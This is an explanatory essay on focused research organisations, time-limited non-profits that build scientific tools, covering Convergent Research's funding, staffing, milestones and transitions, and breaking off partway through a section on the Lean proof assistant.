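# Focused Research Organizations: time-limited non-profits for science that universities and companies leave undone

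## What a focused research organisation is and what gap it is meant to fill

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit that employs a full-time team for a few years, on a fixed budget, to build one tool, dataset or technology for a whole scientific field. Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone, who had worked together on brain mapping at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed the model to the US government in 2020. Philanthropists began funding the first FROs in 2021, and British and American public funders have since begun to support the model. Its advocates argue that universities and companies have good reasons not to build certain useful tools, and that a different kind of employer could build them.

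DNA sequencing illustrates how valuable such a tool can be. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that a second human genome sequence of the same kind would have cost around $50 million in 2003, when the Human Genome Project was completing the first. A good draft of a human genome cost about $14 million in 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015. Marblestone and Gamick write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, an essay from autumn 2025, that reading a million base pairs (the paired chemical letters of DNA) cost more than $5,000 two decades earlier and now costs less than a cent. Researchers now use sequencing to identify species from traces of DNA in air and water, compile atlases of gene activity in different types of cell, and screen small molecules in bulk. The developers of the early sequencing machines did not foresee many of these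 uses.

According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, those prices include labour, chemicals and machines written off over three years, but not the development work that made sequencing better. Several parties had already paid for that work, and no FRO was involved. Marblestone and Gamick credit the improvement to a "fortuitous mixture" of the Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industrial innovation. They argue that other fields have similar bottlenecks and no reason to expect the same luck.

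Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to find, start and supervise FROs. Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* describes the usual FRO as having an initial grant of $20–50 million, a life of three to seven years and a team of 10 to 30 or more engineers, scientists and managers under full-time executives. The team works towards milestones, which are stated intermediate results that it and its funders use to judge progress. An FRO ends with a transition, in which it either passes its people, tools and data to a lasting non-profit, a company or a public body, or closes. E11 Bio, one of the first FROs, is building an imaging system meant to make mapping the wiring of a brain a hundred times cheaper. Other FROs produce software or datasets.

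### Why the work goes undone

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and its maker cannot easily exclude those who do not pay. A published laboratory method is a clear example, because any number of labs can follow it at once without having to pay its inventor.

Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and 500 academic labs could use it. To recover the cost, the developer would have to collect $60,000 from each lab. The standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is about $250,000 a year, so the fee would take nearly a quarter of a year's funding. Many labs would refuse, which would raise the price for the rest. Those that didn't pay would go without a method they could have used at no extra cost to anyone.

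In *A New Model for Science*, Cvitkovic, Marblestone and colleagues (2022) give three real examples: the Neuropixels probe, which records from neurons; TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning; and UK Biobank, which holds health histories and genetic data on almost 500,000 people. They argue that each cost far more to develop than sales to academic labs and young companies could have recovered. The examples are good evidence that such things are widely used (by 2022, 28,000 approved researchers from 86 countries had worked with Biobank data), but weaker evidence that existing institutions cannot produce them. Google built TensorFlow and gave it away, so a large company will sometimes pay for a public good that helps its other business. Biobank is also not a public good in the strict sense, because it turns away researchers it has not approved. The owners of many datasets could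 charge for access but choose not to, because charging would defeat the purpose.

A professor runs a university lab with a changing group of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and each of them needs papers with their own name in a prominent place to advance their career. Rodriques and Marblestone originally complained that this system of individual credit discourages systematic teamwork. Wagen (2022), in *Structural Diversity in Science*, points out that new faculty have five to seven years before they apply for tenure, with inexperienced students and few resources, and so choose projects likely to work within that period. Building a tool takes up too much of that time. Doctoral students stay only four to six years, so the longer they spend learning a difficult skill, the less time they have to use it.

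Grants fit this arrangement and reinforce it. In *Science*, a report to the president, Michael Kratsios (2026), director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes the NIH's standard grant as well suited to small teams testing a hypothesis. He argues that no single investigator can assemble a project needing tens of millions of dollars and dozens of people, and that frequent turnover of trainees interrupts long engineering work.

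Research on microbes shows the effect of these pressures. Researchers overwhelmingly work with two, the bacterium *E. coli* and yeast, although countless others have abilities that might be useful in medicine or industry. A biologist who took up an unfamiliar organism would first have to learn to grow it and alter its genes, which, as Marblestone explained in *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, means a long wait before the first good paper and the next grant. A company that needs a product within a few years will also choose a well-understood organism. Everybody would benefit from a toolkit for new microbes, but no single lab or company would gain enough to make one. Tom Kalil, who helped to start Convergent while at the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, called the result individually rational and collectively irrational in Tyton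 Partners' *How Schmidt Futures is Innovating Philanthropic Funding for Scientific Advancement (Part 2)* (2023).

Start-ups do have the engineers, managers and single purpose, but they are not free to give the result away. A typical venture capital fund, as Cvitkovic and colleagues describe it, must invest all its money and return the profits to its own investors within ten years. A start-up that spent five of those years on an open dataset would hand its rivals the benefit, so its investors will push it to keep the data private or turn the tool into one profitable product. Drug companies face a similar choice between developing their next medicine and building a platform for basic biology. This argument has limits, since companies did much to lower the price of sequencing, where they had a large market of paying customers. It applies where the users are few or poor, or where the tool is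 most useful when everybody has it.

Governments can pay for public goods directly, and they do so for the largest projects. The Human Genome Project took about 13 years and about $2.7 billion of US funding, which covered technology development and other work as well as sequencing. But Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, remarks that a country takes on a project like this only perhaps once or twice in a generation. Each one needs its own political campaign, and no legislature will mount a campaign for something like a $30 million microscope. This leaves a gap for mid-sized projects, which Kratsios puts at tens of millions of dollars, ten to a hundred people and about five years.

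Scientists have found other ways round the problem. More than 60,000 experimentalists built the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures that helped make possible the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now predict how proteins fold. That worked because the job could be divided into thousands of pieces, each small enough for one lab and worth a paper on its own. A new imaging machine can't be divided that way, because its optics, chemistry and software have to fit one another. A lab that built only a third of the machine would have little to show for it.

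### From a thesis chapter to public money

The idea came out of neuroscientist Ed Boyden's lab at MIT, where Marblestone, Rodriques and Andrew Payne had tried to start large brain-mapping projects and found no suitable support. Rodriques argued for a new kind of organisation in the last chapter of a 2019 doctoral thesis, according to MIT (2025). Marblestone then spent part of 2020 interviewing scientists in dozens of other fields, who described the same gap.

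That September, in a memo for the next US administration, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked for 16 FROs at a total cost of about $1 billion. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years. An FRO should be transformative, meaning that it made other people's later research cheaper, faster or more reliable, and focused, with measurable goals, a limited life and core staff who worked nowhere else. A single programme manager, rather than a committee of reviewers, could choose the projects, so that ideas without consensus support had a chance. The government had already funded similar projects, notably five quantum research centres at $25 million a year each, but creating them had taken an act of Congress, and Rodriques and Marblestone mainly wanted a routine way to set up such projects.

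Private donors funded FROs before governments did. Convergent launched E11 Bio, under Payne, and the microbe project Cultivarium in 2021. In January 2022 Marblestone, Rodriques and colleagues presented the proposal to scientists in a *Nature* comment, *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*. "Non-profit start-up" is still a good short description of an FRO. By August 2022 three were running, all American and all funded by philanthropy. Convergent had launched almost a dozen by autumn 2025. Convergent Research (2026) announced two more in April with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The US National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative, also from 2026, offers federal money to similar independent teams.

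The proposers have changed their minds about several things, including how long an FRO should last. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with both of them, Rodriques recalled the early idea that funders should provide five years of money up front, after which the FRO would wind down or turn into something else. Rodriques now regards this as only a useful guideline, and thinks a mission should get three years or seven if it needs them, and may be split into three separate projects if it needs those instead of a single unified effort.

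FRO goals have also become more flexible. In 2022, Cvitkovic, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues wrote that an FRO could change its strategy but that "the goals do not change". Three years later, Marblestone and Gamick reported that milestones written years ahead, as in American defence research contracts, had proved hard to forecast. They now prefer a fixed overall aim with near-term goals that the team revises several times a year. They also advise go/no-go points, planned tests of a project's premise that may lead the team to abandon the project.

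Movable terms and milestones seem sensible for research, but they give a funder less to hold a team to. Kalil told Tyton Partners that philanthropists like FROs because the commitment is not open-ended, and Cvitkovic and colleagues defended fixed goals partly because outsiders could understand them. Funders who accept the changes therefore have to rely on the go/no-go point for much of the accountability that a fixed end date used to provide. Marblestone also suggests judging FROs over periods closer to ten years, which is longer than any of them is supposed to last.

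### How an FRO differs from other research bodies

Many of the FRO's features are old, but their combination sets it apart. The table compares it with four familiar arrangements. In an ARPA-style programme, modelled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a government programme manager picks a technical goal and pays outside teams to pursue it.

| | Who decides | Who employs the staff | What counts as success | What happens at the end |
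|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | A full-time chief executive, within an aim agreed with funders | The FRO | A tool, dataset or method that a field adopts | Transition to a non-profit, company or public body, or closure |
| University lab | A professor, within the terms of each grant | The university; many staff are trainees | Papers, new grants, trained students | The professor seeks the next grant |
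| Start-up | Founders and a board that answers to investors | The company | Revenue, growth and a return for investors | Sale, stock-market listing, continued trading or failure |
| ARPA-style programme | A programme manager at the agency | The universities and companies under contract | A demonstrated technology that others carry forward | Contracts expire and the teams disperse |
| Permanent institute | A director and senior scientists | The institute | Discoveries and services over decades | No planned end |

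The ARPA-style programme is the closest existing model to an FRO, and it gives sceptics their strongest argument that a new form is unnecessary. Rodriques and Marblestone themselves put the cost of an FRO close to that of a DARPA project, and Kratsios writes that the ARPA model already fills the gap in mid-scale technology development. The proposers answer that an ARPA manager can coordinate five university labs, but the students in them still need papers and the professors still need the next grant. An FRO employs everyone directly, so their success depends on a single product. This argument is persuasive for a machine whose parts depend on each other. Outside contracts look better where separate teams can work on separate components, or where the manager wants several approaches to compete. The two models can also run in sequence, and the 2020 memo allowed for FROs that grow out of a DARPA-like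 programme.

Permanent institutes can also do this sort of work. One of the memo's points of comparison is the Allen Institute's atlas of the mouse brain, which cost about $55 million. Cvitkovic and colleagues accept that institutes and national laboratories sometimes run large, focused projects internally. They claim that the FRO has an advantage because people outside these institutions can start one, much as a founder can start a company without first joining a large one.

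A planned ending also gives a focused research organisation less time to drift towards the usual forms of research institution. Asimov Press' *Why Do Research Institutes Often Look the Same?* describes this drift as a "regression to the institutional mean", in which staff who still want academic rewards gradually make a new institute more academic, while venture money makes a private research lab behave like any other start-up. The short life does not remove the cause of the drift, because people who expect to look for a university job in four years still have a strong reason to publish.

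Kratsios rates how well universities, corporate laboratories and federal laboratories suit seven kinds of activity. For new institutions, the entry is "by design" in all seven, which describes what somebody could set up, not how well FROs perform. Evidence of their performance has to come from individual cases.

### What a person-year costs

An FRO with $30 million and 20 staff for five years has 100 person-years of work, at $300,000 each. That has to cover pay and benefits, laboratory equipment and supplies, rent, computing, outside contractors, and the lawyers and accountants that any independent organisation needs. The figure varies widely with the kind of work. With the same budget over five years, a software team of 30 would cost $200,000 per person each year, and a hardware team of ten with expensive instruments would cost $600,000.

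The NIH grant of $250,000 a year supports a university project rather than a single person. The example FRO spends $6 million a year, as much as 24 such grants. Rodriques and Marblestone spoke of roughly ten times a typical academic grant, so they presumably had larger grants in mind. If one NIH grant pays for a postdoctoral researcher, a student and a technician, along with their supplies, a person-year costs roughly $83,000, and the FRO looks more than three and a half times as expensive per person.

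Part of that difference is bookkeeping, because the university often pays most of the professor's salary and owns the building. NIH contributes to such overheads on top of a grant's direct costs, so $250,000 may understate what the public spends. Students also accept low pay because they are getting an education. Some of the difference is a real saving from scale. The director of a university computing centre, commenting in the Good Science Project's newsletter, reported that large institutions can often run their own computing for half the price of cloud services or less, because they have enough users to spread the fixed costs. A team of 20 in rented premises lacks that advantage, and the same applies to microscopes, animal facilities and workshops.

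Universities are cheaper per person-year, but funders should compare the cost of a finished tool that other people can use. On the rough figures above, an FRO breaks even if each of its person-years brings the tool three and a half times as much closer to completion as a university person-year does. That is hard to achieve on work a student can do well alone. It is much easier on a system that needs optical engineers, chemists and programmers working side by side for four years, because a series of students may never finish it at any price. Kratsios also reports that federally funded researchers lose nearly half their working hours to administration, and an FRO that already has its funding should avoid some of this. Nobody is likely to test the comparison directly, because that would mean building the same tool twice.

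Universities train scientists while doing research. FROs train few and recruit people whom universities and companies have already trained, so a science system that moved most of its money into FROs would eventually run short of staff for them. Marblestone and Gamick do not propose this. They think most research does not need an FRO, because universities, companies and government institutions are each particularly good at some types of work.

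### How to recognise an FRO-shaped problem

The proposers call a bottleneck that suits the model an "FRO-shaped problem", and they and their allies have offered several ways to spot one. In the interview with the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone first asks would-be founders, "What will you build?" Acceptable answers include "Proteomics a hundred times cheaper" (proteomics is the large-scale measurement of proteins) and a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, but not an intention to investigate a question, solve a general area or form a strong collaboration.

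Kalil's test is whether 20 to 30 people, working on nothing else for five years, could reach the goal. If that depends on a massive conceptual advance, Kalil would rather support a thousand people in a hundred academic labs and hope that one of them has the necessary insight. A team can schedule the engineering of a better microscope, but not the discovery of a theory of consciousness. An FRO should therefore carry plenty of engineering risk but little risk that the basic science is missing. This is hard to reconcile with the demand, also Marblestone's, that the product be "massively and disruptively better" than anything available. Good candidates are projects where someone has shown the principle on a small scale but nobody has turned it into something others can rely on.

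Cvitkovic and colleagues think the market should pay for a project that has a path to profit. Marblestone warns that work which an existing institution could do, "just with more money", probably does not call for an FRO. A lab that wants a second microscope, for example, needs a bigger grant. The warning is useful if we assume that only the funding changes, while the lab keeps the same students, the same need for papers and the same professor dividing the week among several projects. If the work would still not get done, the obstacle is the organisation. Without that assumption, the warning would rule out almost every FRO, since a rich enough university could hire 20 engineers and leave them alone for five years. Cvitkovic and colleagues add that a project that does not need a founder's undivided attention probably does not need an FRO either.

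The last requirement is that people outside the team want to use the product. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted tools that speed up a whole field, and Marblestone and Gamick have since concluded that a working prototype is not enough to do that. Somebody also has to find users, support them and plan who will maintain the tool after the team has gone. A proposal that meets every technical requirement can still fail this one if only the people who would build the product want it.

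From conversations with scientists in many fields, Marblestone and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities fit the FRO model. At $20–50 million each, all of them would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, compared with the roughly $200 billion the US government spends on research and development every year. The estimate comes from people whose organisation exists to launch FROs, and it includes problems that look suitable before anyone has hired a team and tried to solve them.

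## Convergent Research: how FROs are found, funded, staffed and supervised

Most of what is known about running FROs comes from Convergent Research, the parent organisation of the FROs it starts. In autumn 2025 Marblestone and Gamick knew of no other organisation dedicated to creating them. Convergent grew out of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Before his fellowship there, Marblestone was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and chief strategy officer of Kernel, a brain-computer interface company, according to Convergent Research's *Adam Marblestone*. Gamick ran Convergent's operations and later became its president. In November 2026 Convergent announced on its home page, *A mission control for frontier technology*, that Marblestone would step down as chief executive after five years and become an adviser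 on 1 December.

Most claims that Convergent's FROs have succeeded come from Convergent, which helps design the organizations, raises money for them and sits on their boards.

### Mapping what is missing

Scientists have little reason to plan a $30 million project that nobody has offered to fund, because planning takes time away from experiments and papers. Reid (2023) reports in *Science Philanthropy* that Megan Blewett, a Convergent board member, found that most academics struggled to imagine what they would do with such a budget because they had always worked with small grants and small teams. Convergent therefore looks for ideas itself. The innovation scholars Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu describe this as drawing out "intellectual dark matter", ideas that would otherwise remain unknown.

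Convergent calls the search "roadmapping". It holds workshops and competitions, reviews the literature, and hires fellows to work out which capabilities a field lacks. Convergent Research's *About us* lists questions that guide the search, including which constraints define what is possible today, whether a new technology could bypass them, and what scientists should attempt if money and coordination were no obstacle. Convergent then considers how a finished tool would reach its users, and drops ideas that an existing kind of institution could carry out.

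Among the ideas that remain, Marblestone and Gamick prefer those near the "trunk" of the technology tree, a term from strategy games in which players must acquire simple capabilities before the inventions that depend on them. They had a hunch that mathematics was close to the trunk because so many sciences rely on it. Early in their roadmapping they picked out Lean, a proof assistant (software in which people write mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step). AI developers have since used Lean heavily in systems that prove theorems. One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence that Convergent can recognise trunk technologies in advance, though the preference for them is plausible. A fair test would look at all its hunches from the same period, including any that failed.

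In April 2025 Convergent published some of this work as the Gap Map, a public database covering 20 scientific fields. According to Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, the database links gaps, foundational capabilities and resources. A gap is a bottleneck in research, and a foundational capability is a mid-sized tool, technology or dataset that could remove it. Resources are the organisations, funding programmes, papers, prototypes and people that might help create that capability. For example, the difficulty of growing and altering unfamiliar microbes would be a gap, a general toolkit for doing so would be a capability, and the FRO Cultivarium would be a resource.

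Convergent drew on hundreds of conversations to make the map. The map's introduction, Convergent Research's *About*, says it is neither a comprehensive survey nor a prioritised roadmap, though Convergent hopes to add information on urgency and likely impact. The map therefore shows what Convergent thinks is missing, but not why it started its present FROs before others.

The estimate of 100 to 200 problems suited to FROs also depends on how the problems are divided. Cheaper proteomics could count as one missing capability, or as three if single cells, blood and solid tissue each needed a different machine. The estimate makes it plausible that there is work for many more FROs than Convergent could start, but it is too rough to use for setting a budget.

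### From proposal to launch

By March 2023 Convergent had received more than 300 proposals, according to Schmidt Futures (2023). Two and a half years later it had launched almost a dozen FROs. In an open call with Britain's ARIA, nearly 100 teams applied, five took part in a six-month residency, and two FROs followed. These low ratios might reflect high standards or weak proposals, but a shortage of money is certainly part of the reason, since Marblestone and Gamick say there are many more suitable problems than Convergent can support.

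Before launch, Convergent helps founders narrow the project, draw up a technical plan, prepare a budget and find donors, according to its *About FROs*. In the interview with the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone advised founders to bring together scientific, technical and managerial skills and to make sure everyone agrees on the aim from the start. He advised against settling too early who will hold which post, because roles change as a team learns to work together.

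Outside scientists have reviewed every Convergent FRO. Marblestone found their comments valuable but thinks a committee should not design an FRO, and that much depends on whether reviewers understand how ambitious these projects are meant to be. The reviewers therefore seem to advise rather than decide. This protects unusual ideas, which was one of the aims of the 2020 memo, but it also lets a project go ahead over their objections if Convergent and a donor still believe in it.

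Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* named eight FROs in April 2026. That month, Convergent Research and ARIA launched two more, Meridial and Echo Labs, bringing the table to ten. Marblestone has also mentioned an FRO for faster and cheaper astronomy. In the table, "by" before a year means that the FRO existed in that year but may have started earlier.

| FRO | Field | Intended product | Start |
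|---|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Neuroscience | Technology for mapping the circuits of whole mammalian brains | 2021 |
| Cultivarium | Synthetic biology | Tools for working with little-used microbes | 2021 |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) | Proteomics | Methods for analysing proteins on a scale over 100 times larger | 2023 |
| EvE Bio | Pharmacology | Data on the unknown molecular targets of approved drugs | 2023 |
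| Lean FRO | Mathematics | A proof assistant and related software | by 2023 |
| Forest Neurotech | Neurotechnology | An ultrasound interface for the whole brain | by 2023 |
| [C]Worthy | Climate | Tools for measuring how much carbon the ocean can be made to absorb | by 2023 |
| IMPRINT | Immunology | A way to reconstruct past disease from white blood cells | by 2026 |
| Meridial | Neuroscience | Infrastructure for mapping connections in living brains | 2026 |
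| Echo Labs | Ecology | Infrastructure for "ecological intelligence" | 2026 |

### Who pays

By August 2026 Convergent had secured almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions. If it kept nothing for its own work and divided the money evenly among 11 FROs, each would get about $36 million, well within Convergent's usual range.

The Schmidts' money was especially important at the start. Cause IQ's *Convergent Research*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists a $9.2 million gift from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation in 2022. Convergent's total revenue that year was $11.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc*, so the Schmidts supplied about four-fifths of it if Convergent booked the full gift that year. In March 2023 Schmidt Futures and Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, together committed $50 million,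 and Convergent launched PTI and EvE Bio with this support. A year later Convergent announced another $14 million from Eric Schmidt for Forest Neurotech.

Some of the other money is hard to trace. Cause IQ lists $10.7 million from Fidelity's charitable fund and $3.7 million from Schwab's. Both funds hold money that clients have set aside for charity, and can pass it on without naming them. The Merkin Family Foundation and the Probabilistic Computing Foundation gave $1 million each. Granted AI's *Convergent Research Inc*, another profile based on tax filings, attributes $50.1 million to a single foundation. That is more than a quarter of the contributions Convergent reported from 2022 to 2024, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same years.

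Convergent's current list of donors is much more varied. It includes the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Wellcome Trust and a few government bodies, such as the US energy research agency ARPA-E. But public money came late, and Convergent's tax return for 2023, reproduced by Intellispect, shows no government grants.

### Why FROs need their money early

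Convergent tries to secure as much of an FRO's budget as it can before launch, ideally from several donors who share the aim. Marblestone and Gamick explain that raising money is hard for all researchers, and harder still for a fast-moving FRO that needs more halfway through.

The example FRO from the previous section, which spends $500,000 a month, shows why. If a donor takes nine months to decide on a grant, the FRO needs $4.5 million in hand to keep its team together. A start-up could point to its sales or offer investors a share of the company, but the FRO has only a half-built tool to show, and a new donor has to take on a project that somebody else chose. If the engineers leave during the wait, the tool may be worth little.

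Convergent has little spare money to rescue an FRO. At the end of 2023 it had net assets of $74.6 million, but donors had restricted $66.3 million of this to particular purposes or periods. A gift for brain mapping, for example, cannot simply go to a proteomics team that has run short. Convergent was also still waiting for $39.4 million that donors had pledged. The unrestricted $8.3 million would have paid for about three months of spending across the whole group, which spent $30.2 million that year.

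Donors who fund an FRO early commit most of the money before anyone knows whether the project will work. Marblestone and Gamick would therefore like some FROs to start with just enough to tackle the first problems and find out whether a full-sized organisation makes sense. This would limit the loss from a bad idea, but a team that passed the first test would then need a large sum partway through, when the two say money is hard to raise. Donors could avoid this problem by promising the full amount at the start and releasing most of it only if the team passed an agreed go/no-go point.

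### How donors affect the choice of problems

Rodriques describes the philanthropic system as somewhat ad hoc "match making" between goals, projects, teams and donors. Under this system, a good project can fail to start just because no rich person or foundation cares about its field.

The portfolio is consistent with this. The Schmidts support five of the eight FROs that Convergent named in April 2026, and all five are in biology or neurotechnology. Lean FRO's donors include the Simons and Sloan foundations, which have long supported mathematics. The Grantham Foundation, ClimateWorks and other donors interested in the climate support [C]Worthy. But Reid reports that Convergent began with biology because its founders knew biology, so the Schmidts may have backed what Convergent proposed rather than steered it.

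Convergent has recently added AI-related donors, including the OpenAI Foundation, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Harmonic, which develops AI for mathematics. Marblestone and Gamick now list the control of AI systems among the problems they are investigating, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and coral reefs. Here too, it's hard to tell whether the donors or the ideas came first.

Dependence on a few donors has an advantage, since one convinced person can pay for a project that a committee would turn down. The risk is that a donor loses interest, and it is greatest for an FRO with only one. The portfolio lists the Schmidts as Cultivarium's only funders, so that FRO would have had nobody else to turn to if they had lost interest. Convergent prefers an FRO to have several donors, which reduces this risk but means the team has to satisfy people who may want different things. One of Rodriques'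 main arguments for federal support is that an open government competition would make access to money depend less on personal contacts.

### Who joins, and what they earn

Convergent is a non-stock corporation, so it has no shares to offer. FRO staff also give up the prospect of tenure and much of the freedom to choose their own research. Early on, many people doubted that good scientists would accept these terms.

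Marblestone and Gamick report that recruitment has gone well. FRO founders and staff include former heads of academic departments, co-founders of corporate research laboratories, and managers of large projects at other institutes. Nobel laureates have asked whether the model would suit their own projects. This shows that some distinguished people want to do the work, but the share of candidates who decline offers and the length of time hires stay would be better evidence of whether FROs can recruit in general.

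Pay probably helps. Convergent's tax filings list the pay of its leaders and of several FRO executives, whom it reports among its own employees. In 2024 William Busa, chief executive of EvE Bio, earned $339,000 and Henry Lee of Cultivarium earned $342,000, before benefits. Each earned more than most American professors, and more than a standard NIH grant provides in a year. Among Convergent's leaders, Marblestone earned $431,000 and Gamick $360,000. The highest-paid person listed was William Biederman, chief technology officer of Forest Neurotech, at $472,000. His pay is consistent with Marblestone and Gamick's statement that, even with competitive salaries, they struggle to match large technology companies for some senior posts.

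In 2023 Convergent and its FROs employed 146 people and spent $30.2 million, a rough total cost of $207,000 per employee. The count includes people who worked for only part of the year, so a full person-year cost more, perhaps close to the $300,000 in the earlier example. Pay and benefits made up about 44% of the spending. The rest went on rent, supplies and outside work, including $3.5 million to Butterfly Network, whose ultrasound chips Forest Neurotech decided to use. Marblestone and Gamick say the partnership saved Forest months of work, so an FRO's own staff evidently do not have to build everything.

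### Learning to manage

Good scientists do not always make good managers of an FRO. Graduate schools rarely teach people to run large projects, and a professor who has supervised eight students may have to hire 20 specialists, decide which of two designs to abandon, and dismiss somebody who does not fit. Some founders have found it hard to make important decisions quickly or to release a product before it seems perfect. Academic habits make early release harder, since publishing too soon can damage a scientist's reputation, but toolmakers need to release their work early enough to learn from users.

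Convergent now recommends an executive coach for every FRO leader and advises FROs to hire operational and technical managers from industry early. It has also begun to bring founders together in groups to learn from one another.

Another common mistake, according to Rodriques, is for founders to think that several years of guaranteed money allow them to do research without publishing or talking to donors. He "strenuously" disagrees, because early feedback from readers and donors helps a team correct its mistakes sooner. FROs mostly publish preprints (papers posted online before journal review), since Marblestone considers journals too slow for an organisation that lasts only a few years. Rodriques also warns founders against hiring people with big egos, who he says are sometimes found in academia.

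Convergent handles some of the administration for founders. In October 2025, Convergent Research's *Team* listed a general counsel, a head of finance, a head of people, managers for operations and compliance, and a manager for the "FRO lifecycle". A separate team of 20 could hardly justify hiring all of them. Convergent also keeps lists of trusted suppliers and introduces FROs to possible partners. Founders lose some independence, because the parent organisation that provides these services also supervises them.

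### From fixed milestones to movable ones

In many early FRO proposals, Convergent modelled the milestones on DARPA contracts, which set numerical intermediate and final goals in advance. The 2022 *Nature* comment "Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups" gave two examples of such goals, both easy for donors to check: a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measurement system, and the collection of a specified amount of data.

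Milestones are hard to set in advance because a team building something new does not yet know which part will cause trouble. Suppose it promises to double the speed of a microscope's camera by the third year, but discovers in the second that preparing the samples takes most of the time. A faster camera would meet the milestone but barely speed up the research. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams learned most from their own failures, which nobody could write into a schedule years ahead.

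Measures used for start-ups did not work much better. Investors can track a company's revenue, users or fundraising, but a team halfway through building a research tool may have no revenue or users and still be progressing as planned.

Convergent therefore adopted its current system of a fixed aim, go/no-go points and adjustable near-term goals. The near-term goals include intermediate milestones, which show whether the approach is working or the team should try another, and quarterly tasks, which can be as small as hiring a lab manager or rerunning a set of samples.

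### Whether looser milestones weaken accountability

A team that can change its intermediate goals can also hide a failure by changing them. The best protection is an overall aim that outsiders can measure. E11 Bio's aim of mapping brain wiring at a hundredth of the present cost is measurable, as is EvE Bio's aim of finding the unknown targets of every approved drug. Lean FRO's aim on the portfolio page, to "advance the formal mathematics revolution", is not measurable, so outsiders would have to judge that FRO by who uses its software and what they do with it.

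Even a numerical aim can shift, as PTI's has. When Schmidt Futures announced PTI in 2023, it said PTI would measure proteins in single cells at a hundredth of the cost. Convergent describes the aim in its portfolio as scaling protein analysis by more than 100 times. Marblestone and Gamick have reported that researchers can analyse nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel, and Marblestone has separately claimed a 27-fold improvement in cost-performance. These measures are related, since running more samples together should make each one cheaper, but they are not the same. Donors who want to hold PTI to its original promise should ask each year for the cost per cell, including labour and equipment, calculated by the same method.

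Convergent is well placed to ask such questions. It sits on FRO boards, acts as an intermediary with donors, and can guide a change of leadership or strategy. Marblestone and Gamick call this role "mission control". Unlike a distant donor, Convergent can often tell whether a missed milestone results from poor work or a sensible change of plan. But it also helps teams argue for changes of direction, and it chose the projects. Closing one would make its judgment look worse to the donors it needs for the next project.

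Convergent's own board does not entirely remove this conflict. Two of its five unpaid members in 2024, Tom Kalil and Cheryl Martin, had written the *Nature* comment with Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues. People who believe in a model may supervise it well, but they have less reason to ask whether it was a mistake.

A team that can change its goals should at least write down in advance what result would make it stop. Convergent already uses external reviews to mark progress. These reviews would be a stronger check if the reviewers reported directly to donors at each go/no-go point, and if the team kept a dated record of every goal it changed and why.

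There is still little outside evidence on the results of FROs. Rodriques, who has good reason to praise the model, calls it "still an experiment, or really many experiments". Tax filings report finances and pay, but not whether a tool works. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) describes the closest thing to an independent assessment of the model, though Convergent UK is a partner in it. In that project, Gemma Milne is examining whether FROs could strengthen British research.

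### Planning the transition

Convergent asks each FRO to think from the start about where its work will go when the money runs out. The options can overlap. For example, an FRO might remain a non-profit that sells services, or license its technology to a company while publishing its data.

The choice affects the work long before the FRO's term ends. A tool that volunteers will maintain needs clear documentation and people outside the team who can repair it, while a company may want patents and a product that customers will pay for. Each FRO recruits an impact committee, separate from its scientific advisers, whose members suggest routes to wider use and introduce the team to possible adopters. During its funded term, [C]Worthy brought in CarbonPlan, a climate data non-profit, to package and distribute [C]Worthy's models of carbon removal.

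Convergent's first wave of transitions was under way by autumn 2025. Marblestone has since said that a small number of FROs have become new non-profits, and that the first major spin-outs, companies formed to carry on an FRO's technology, would follow soon. Few of the FROs could have supported themselves on their earnings at that stage. In 2024 Convergent reported $819,000 in income from services, less than 2% of its spending that year.

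## The Lean FRO: open software for computer-checked proofs

The Lean FRO develops Lean, a free programming language and proof assistant. It works in public and publishes its plans, so outsiders can judge it more easily than most of Convergent's projects. Mathematicians were using Lean years before the FRO existed, and AI companies now use it to train their systems and to check those systems' proofs. Volunteers and companies built much of what Lean's users rely on, so Lean's success is weaker evidence for the FRO model than it appears.

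### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. Occasionally a missing step turns out to be wrong. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and the rules of logic.

Here is a small theorem in Lean, which states that zero plus any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) equals that number:

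```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The statement 0 + n = n needs a proof, even though it looks obvious, because Lean defines addition by just two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (k + 1) is (n + k) + 1. The first rule deals with a zero on the right, and here the zero is on the left.

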